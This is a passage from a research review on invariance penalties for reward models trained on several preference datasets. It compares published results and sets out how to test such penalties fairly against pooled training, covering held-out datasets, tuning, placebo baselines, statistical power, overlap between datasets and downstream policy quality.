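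| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |
| Average | 1,431 | 2,829 | 3,793 |

The smoothness penalty alone produced about 60 percent of the average gain. With two other reward-learning algorithms, the IRMv1 penalty beat both alternatives on all five robots, though many returns varied widely between runs.

It is less clear that the penalty removed shortcuts. The demonstrations came from pretrained policies, with random noise added to 30 percent of their actions. If every demonstrator had the same amount of noise, all the environments had the same distribution, and the penalty could respond only to chance differences among ten demonstrations. The penalty would then protect against overfitting, which is useful but does not require dividing the data into environments.

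Grunenwald and colleagues set the strength of each shortcut in their text classification experiments, so the environments did differ. IRM's gains on unseen data were so large partly because the tests were extreme. In six of the nine tests, the shortcut agreed with the label about 80 percent of the time in training but pointed to the wrong answer in every test example.

The reported accuracies also allow a rough estimate for milder changes, assuming that each classifier's accuracy stays fixed both on examples where the shortcut is right and on those where it is wrong. IRM is then more accurate than pooled training if the shortcut is right in less than a certain share of new examples, which ranges from 51 to 77 percent across the six tasks. At 78 percent, pooled training is more accurate on all six. How reliably length predicts the preferred response varies by only a few points between preference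 datasets, so a penalty that stopped a reward model from using length could easily lower its accuracy overall.

The researchers also varied the amount of label noise, which is relevant because preference labels are noisy. As they flipped more labels, pooled training relied more on the shortcut, while IRM's accuracy on unseen data changed little. But they used the same noise rate in both environments, so the experiment does not test what happens when judges are more careful in one source than in another.

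### Tuning of the baselines

None of the three reward-model papers describes a full search over settings for its baselines. Wu and Choudhury found that changing the batch size made no significant difference to ordinary training, and that the weight decay that stabilized DIAL on noisy posts did not help the baseline. In the test with ten labeled pairs, they lowered DIAL's learning rate but do not mention trying this for the baseline. They averaged three runs and reported standard errors.

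Ye and colleagues report no error bars and don't describe retuning any baseline. They set PRISM's penalty strengths by a fixed schedule rather than tuning them, so its advantage does not come from a long search over their values.

Yang and colleagues ran their baselines at the original papers' settings, which may have hurt InfoRM's results. InfoRM limits information in a similar way to CausalRM but does not divide the features. Its coefficient for that limit was 0.1, compared with 0.001 in CausalRM, and CausalRM's accuracy fell when they raised its coefficient to 0.01. Unless the two programs scale the term differently, InfoRM's limit was far too strict for this task. In mathematics, the policy trained with InfoRM often left out the final answer, and average accuracy on the familiar tests fell from 66.9 to 48.0 percent.

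The same problem affects the test of whether dividing the features helps. The version of CausalRM without the division matches InfoRM exactly on all seven mathematics accuracies, so it is probably the same model. Its lower accuracy could come from the stricter limit. CausalRM's settings are also near the peak of a sweep that the researchers scored on the mathematics test benchmarks. They used the same settings for dialogue, so this affects the dialogue results less.

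Ovinnikov and colleagues tried four nonzero strengths for the IRMv1 penalty and two for the smoothness penalty, and describe testing combinations of the two. If the IRMv1 results could come from any combination, they are the best of 12 settings for each robot, compared with two for the smoothness penalty and one for no penalty. Picking the best of more settings raises the reported return even when the penalty has no effect.

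Two of the papers include a baseline that adds a text-generation loss, as GRM does, and their results are opposite. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, adding this loss raised the RewardBench score by 2.3 points over pooled training. In Wu and Choudhury's experiments, it did worse than ordinary training in three of four transfers, by 9.7 points in one of them. The data and models differed, but a baseline that varies this much makes leads of one to four points over it hard to interpret.

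### The gains side by side

| Study | What the method holds invariant | Environments | Baseline | Gain on unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Choudhury (DIAL) | Distribution of the features | One labeled domain and one unlabeled target | Ordinary training on the labeled domain | 4.0 points across languages, 3.2 from formal to original posts |
| Ye and colleagues (PRISM) | Reward, when named shortcuts change | None, with eight sources pooled | Pooled training with the same base model | 3.1 points on RewardBench |
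| Yang and colleagues (CausalRM) | Reward, when "non-causal" features change | None, with HH-RLHF as the only source | Ordinary training on HH-RLHF | 2.6 points on average, −0.3 on SHP |
| Ovinnikov and colleagues | Best reward weights for each demonstrator | Demonstrators | No penalty, or a smoothness penalty | Average return of 3,793, compared with 1,431 and 2,829 |
| Grunenwald and colleagues | Best classifier for each environment | Two sets with different shortcut strengths | Pooled training | 6.9 to 58.1 points with shortcuts reversed |

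## What a fair comparison with pooled training requires

A direct test would train reward models on the same preference datasets, some with an invariance penalty and others with pooled training, then compare them on a dataset that none of them has seen. Public data is enough for this. But the differences are likely to be small, perhaps one or two points of accuracy, and common experimental mistakes can create or hide a difference of that size.

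### Holding out one dataset at a time

A researcher could start with five datasets about general helpfulness, such as UltraFeedback, SHP, HelpSteer3, the Arena comparisons and the helpful part of HH-RLHF. The researcher would then use leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, training each method on four datasets and testing it on the fifth, until each dataset has been the test set once.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much testing on prompts from the training datasets can overstate a classifier's performance on new datasets. Fomin trained simple classifiers to recognize malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. The measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the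 same datasets, but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The gap for reward models is probably smaller. Most of Fomin's datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could label a prompt correctly by recognizing its dataset. Both responses in a preference pair come from the same dataset, so recognizing it doesn't help predict which one is preferred. However, Fomin found an accuracy gap of 12.5 points even on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

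A test that holds out one dataset should also hold out closely related ones. When Fomin held out a whole category of attack instead of one dataset, accuracy on directly harmful requests fell from 71.1 to 44.6 percent, because the model could no longer train on one of the category's two datasets while being tested on the other. Similarly, UltraFeedback would not test a reward model on a new judge if the model had trained on other GPT-4 labels, since GPT-4 also labeled UltraFeedback.

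### Choosing the penalty strength

All methods need the same base model and training pairs, and the same number of hyperparameter settings and random seeds. Researchers should also repeat the whole hyperparameter search with new random choices, since a method can win one search by luck. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that the rule for choosing the final model is part of the method, so researchers should fix it before they see the results.

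On Colored MNIST, IRM had a large lead over pooled training when settings were chosen on the test environment, but no lead when they were chosen on data from the training environments. Choosing settings by leaving out each training environment in turn gave IRM a lead of 2.1 points in the first version of the study. This last method suits reward models best. Choosing settings on preference pairs from the training datasets would favor a weak penalty, because a strong one lowers accuracy on those pairs.

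Following the rule takes a lot of compute, but each training run in the search can help choose settings for two held-out datasets. There are ten ways to leave out two of five datasets and train on the other three. With 20 settings, each method therefore needs 200 runs for the search and five for the final models, or 615 runs in total if everything is repeated three times. Researchers could use small models for these runs.

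Choosing the penalty strength on the held-out dataset would save most of that work, but it can make a useless penalty look good. Suppose 20 penalty strengths give 20 reward models that are exactly as good as the pooled one, and any two models disagree on 15 percent of 2,000 test pairs. By chance, the best of the 20 will score about 1.1 percentage points higher than the pooled model on average, and it will beat the pooled model 20 times in 21. If the strength is chosen separately on each of the five held-out datasets, the penalty will win on all five 78 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if the strength is fixed in advance.

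Giving pooled training 20 trials on the test set would remove this unfair advantage. But both methods would then have used labels from the held-out dataset, which a developer facing a new source does not have.

### The baselines

The IRM penalty changes several things about training at once, and any of them could produce a gain unrelated to invariance. Five baselines can separate these explanations.

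| Baseline | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Tuned pooled training | The penalty's developers tuned it more carefully |
| Pooled training with equal batches from each source | Small sources received more weight |
| Pooled training with a separate reward scale for each source | The model allowed for more and less careful judges |
| Pooled training that stays close to the pretrained model | Training damaged fewer useful features |
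| The same penalty with shuffled source labels | Any similar penalty would have reduced overfitting |

The penalties usually require equal batches from each dataset, so a fair comparison also needs a baseline that uses equal batches without a penalty. On the CivilComments toxicity task, IRM gained 10 points over pooled training, but *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* lists almost the same accuracy for training that only reweights the examples (66.2 percent) as for IRM (66.3 percent). On Amazon reviews, reweighting and IRM both scored 52.4 percent. Reweighting alone could account for IRM's whole effect on these two text tasks.

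In the third baseline, the model multiplies the score difference between two responses by a positive number learned for each training source. The model can rank responses from a new source without this number, because a positive scale never changes which response ranks higher. The fourth baseline could be the representation anchoring of Le and colleagues, which improved most but not all transfers to new datasets.

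### Shuffled source labels

The fifth baseline serves as a placebo. The training code draws each batch exactly as in the real run, then randomly reassigns the source labels among the batch's pairs before computing the penalty. The data, batch size, warm-up and hyperparameter search stay the same, but the groups no longer correspond to sources.

The IRMv1 penalty can change the model even when examples are assigned to groups at random. The slopes then differ between groups only by chance, but the penalty still discourages overconfidence across the whole batch. If the code squares one noisy slope estimate instead of multiplying two independent estimates, the penalty also shrinks the margins. Either effect might improve accuracy on new data.

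*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* includes such a comparison for Fish, the method that rewards similar gradients across environments. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Images | Fish, true groups | Fish, random groups | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial colored shapes (CdSprites) | 100.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 34.3 | 33.4 | 31.7 |
| Photographs from several collections (VLCS) | 77.6 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
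| Photographs, cartoons and other styles (PACS) | 85.5 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| Everyday objects in several styles (OfficeHome) | 68.6 | 66.5 | 66.5 |

On the artificial shapes, the whole gain depended on the true groups. On the satellite images, random groups still produced 1.7 points of the 2.6-point gain, although these results varied a lot between runs. Without the random-group comparison, a reader would have credited the whole satellite gain to matching gradients across environments.

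The PACS row shows why the placebo cannot replace pooled training as a baseline. True groups beat random ones by 1.6 points there, but only because random groups hurt performance. *Rethinking domain generalization in medical image segmentation* (2025) likewise found that shuffled labels clearly worsened two methods on prostate scans from a new medical center. That result shows the two methods use the labels, but not that they outperform pooled training.

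Fomin used a similar control for a method that removes information about the dataset. Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points. Over ten repeats, deleting 16 random directions lowered it by an average of only 0.02 points, so the drop came from what those particular directions encoded.

### How small a gain the test can detect

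Fomin tried seven standard remedies in all, and the best raised accuracy on held-out datasets by 0.7 points. If invariance penalties have effects of this size on reward models, a typical test set is too small to detect them. The standard errors for one model's accuracy and for the difference between two models are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{one}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\frac{q-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

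where p is the accuracy, n the number of test pairs, q the share of pairs on which the two models disagree, and Δ the difference in accuracy. At 70 percent accuracy on 2,000 pairs, the standard error for one model is 1.0 point. If two models disagree on 15 percent of the pairs, the standard error of their difference is 0.9 points. A measured gain of one point then has a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.7 to 2.7, so it proves little. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true one-point gain would take about 11,800 pairs.

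The second formula applies the paired analysis that Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* when two models answer the same questions. Treating the two accuracies as unrelated would give a standard error of 1.4 points. Miller also warns about questions that come in groups. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. UltraFeedback has the same structure, because four responses to a prompt form six pairs. Testing on one pair per prompt avoids the problem.

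Averaging over five held-out datasets of 2,000 pairs reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.4 points, so an average gain of one point would be fairly convincing for those five datasets. It is harder to tell whether the penalty would help on a sixth, because the gain may vary from one dataset to the next. A sign test treats each dataset as one observation and counts only how many the penalty wins. If the methods were equally good, the penalty would win all five comparisons with probability 1/32, or 0.03, and at least four with probability 0.19. Even the 0.03 is a little optimistic, because any two of the five comparisons share three of their four training datasets.

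Testing many methods weakens the evidence further. If six useless methods each had an independent 1 in 32 chance of five wins, at least one would get five wins 17 percent of the time. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers could also name one main comparison in advance, such as IRMv1 against source-balanced pooled training.

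A result near zero should be tested as carefully as a gain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, and equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is too small to matter. For pooled training, the null test would compare two sets of runs that differ only in their random seeds. For an equivalence test, researchers might decide in advance that gains below one point don't matter. The confidence interval for the average over five datasets extends about 0.8 points each way, so they could establish equivalence only if the measured difference were below about 0.2 points.

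To help interpret a failure on real data, researchers could also test the penalty on an artificial shortcut. They could add a stock phrase to more of the preferred responses in some training sources than in others, then check whether the penalty makes the reward model ignore the phrase. If it doesn't, the code or the settings may be at fault, and the failure on real data provides little evidence about invariance.

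### Overlap between datasets

Held-out datasets that share prompts with the training data are less new than they look. Fomin found that 10.5 percent of the examples had exact copies in other datasets, and all of these were harmless prompts. Preference datasets may overlap too, because developers often build new ones from old ones. One training mixture in *RewardBench 2* consists of 80,000 preferences selected from existing datasets.

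Suppose 10 percent of the test pairs also appear in the training data, and the reward model ranks 95 percent of those pairs correctly instead of 70 percent. Its measured accuracy rises by 2.5 points, which is more than the gain most of these experiments are designed to detect. This overlap probably favors pooled training, because a pooled model fits the training pairs more closely than a penalized one.

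To prevent this, researchers can delete from the training data every pair whose prompt exactly or nearly matches a test prompt. Zhou and Li removed both kinds of duplicate when they selected prompts for their benchmark, using text embeddings to find the near matches. Searching for copied responses also helps, since the same response may appear under a reworded prompt. The base model is harder to check. If its developers trained it on UltraFeedback, all the methods start with the same advantage, but UltraFeedback is no longer a new source for any of them.

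### Test labels that follow another standard

Accuracy on a held-out dataset measures agreement with that dataset's judges, including their habits. Suppose the judges prefer the longer response in 60 percent of the test pairs. One reward model ranks 80 percent of those pairs and 55 percent of the rest correctly, while another ranks 72 percent and 67 percent correctly. Both have an overall accuracy of 70 percent, although the second relies much less on length. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for pairs where a known shortcut favors the preferred response and pairs where it favors the other response.

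A common set of test labels would also help. Pukdee and colleagues relabeled their test pairs with a single reward model, which costs little and is consistent but inflates the scores of any model that relies on the same shortcuts. It would be better to sample pairs from all five datasets and have several people judge each pair under the same written instructions. The three views about combining preference data predict different results on the old and new labels.

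| Result | View that it supports |
|---|---|
| The penalty beats all five baselines on both sets of labels, mostly on pairs where a shortcut misleads | Invariance penalties remove shortcuts |
| Tuned, balanced or anchored pooled training does as well as the penalty | Broad data and good tuning are enough |
| True and shuffled source labels give the same gain | Broad data and good tuning, because the penalty only reduces overfitting |
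| The best method depends on whose labels the test uses | The datasets apply different standards |

### From accuracy to a better policy

Even a real gain in accuracy may not produce a better policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this the "proxy gap". Its size depends on the benchmark and on how developers use the reward model. The table shows how strongly accuracy correlated with the quality of the resulting responses in three papers, including *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) and *R-Align* (2026).

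| Paper | Accuracy measured on | Use of the reward model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | Its own benchmark | Picking the best of 16 responses | 0.87 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness* | CARE, a cultural benchmark | Training a policy with GRPO | Above 0.77 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness* | M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark | Training a policy with GRPO | Below 0.32 |
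| *R-Align* | HelpSteer3 | Training a policy | 0.37 |

The *R-Align* figure is low partly because its reward models had such similar accuracies, between 73 and 76 percent. But an invariance penalty would probably also change accuracy by only a few points. *R-Align* found a much higher correlation, 0.95, for a score that also checks the reasons a reward model gives for its verdict. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model gives no reasons, so this score does not apply to it.

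*RewardBench 2* used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, and those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had learned from different prompts than the policy. Using one base model for both easily avoids the first problem. The second resembles the failure that an invariance penalty should prevent, so the most informative test would train the policy on prompts from the held-out dataset.

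Policy training takes a lot of compute, so researchers could limit it to the best pooled baseline, the penalty and the placebo, with the same search over KL penalties and several seeds for each. Picking the best of 16 responses takes less compute and can serve as a first check. However, *RewardBench 2* found that accuracy correlated much more strongly with best-of-16 results than with PPO results, so this check cannot replace the policy test. The judges should not have labeled the training data, and they should also compare responses of similar length, since a policy can win by writing more. With 1,000 independent comparisons and no ties, a win rate of 55 percent is about three standard errors above an even split, but with 100 comparisons, even 60 percent is only two.
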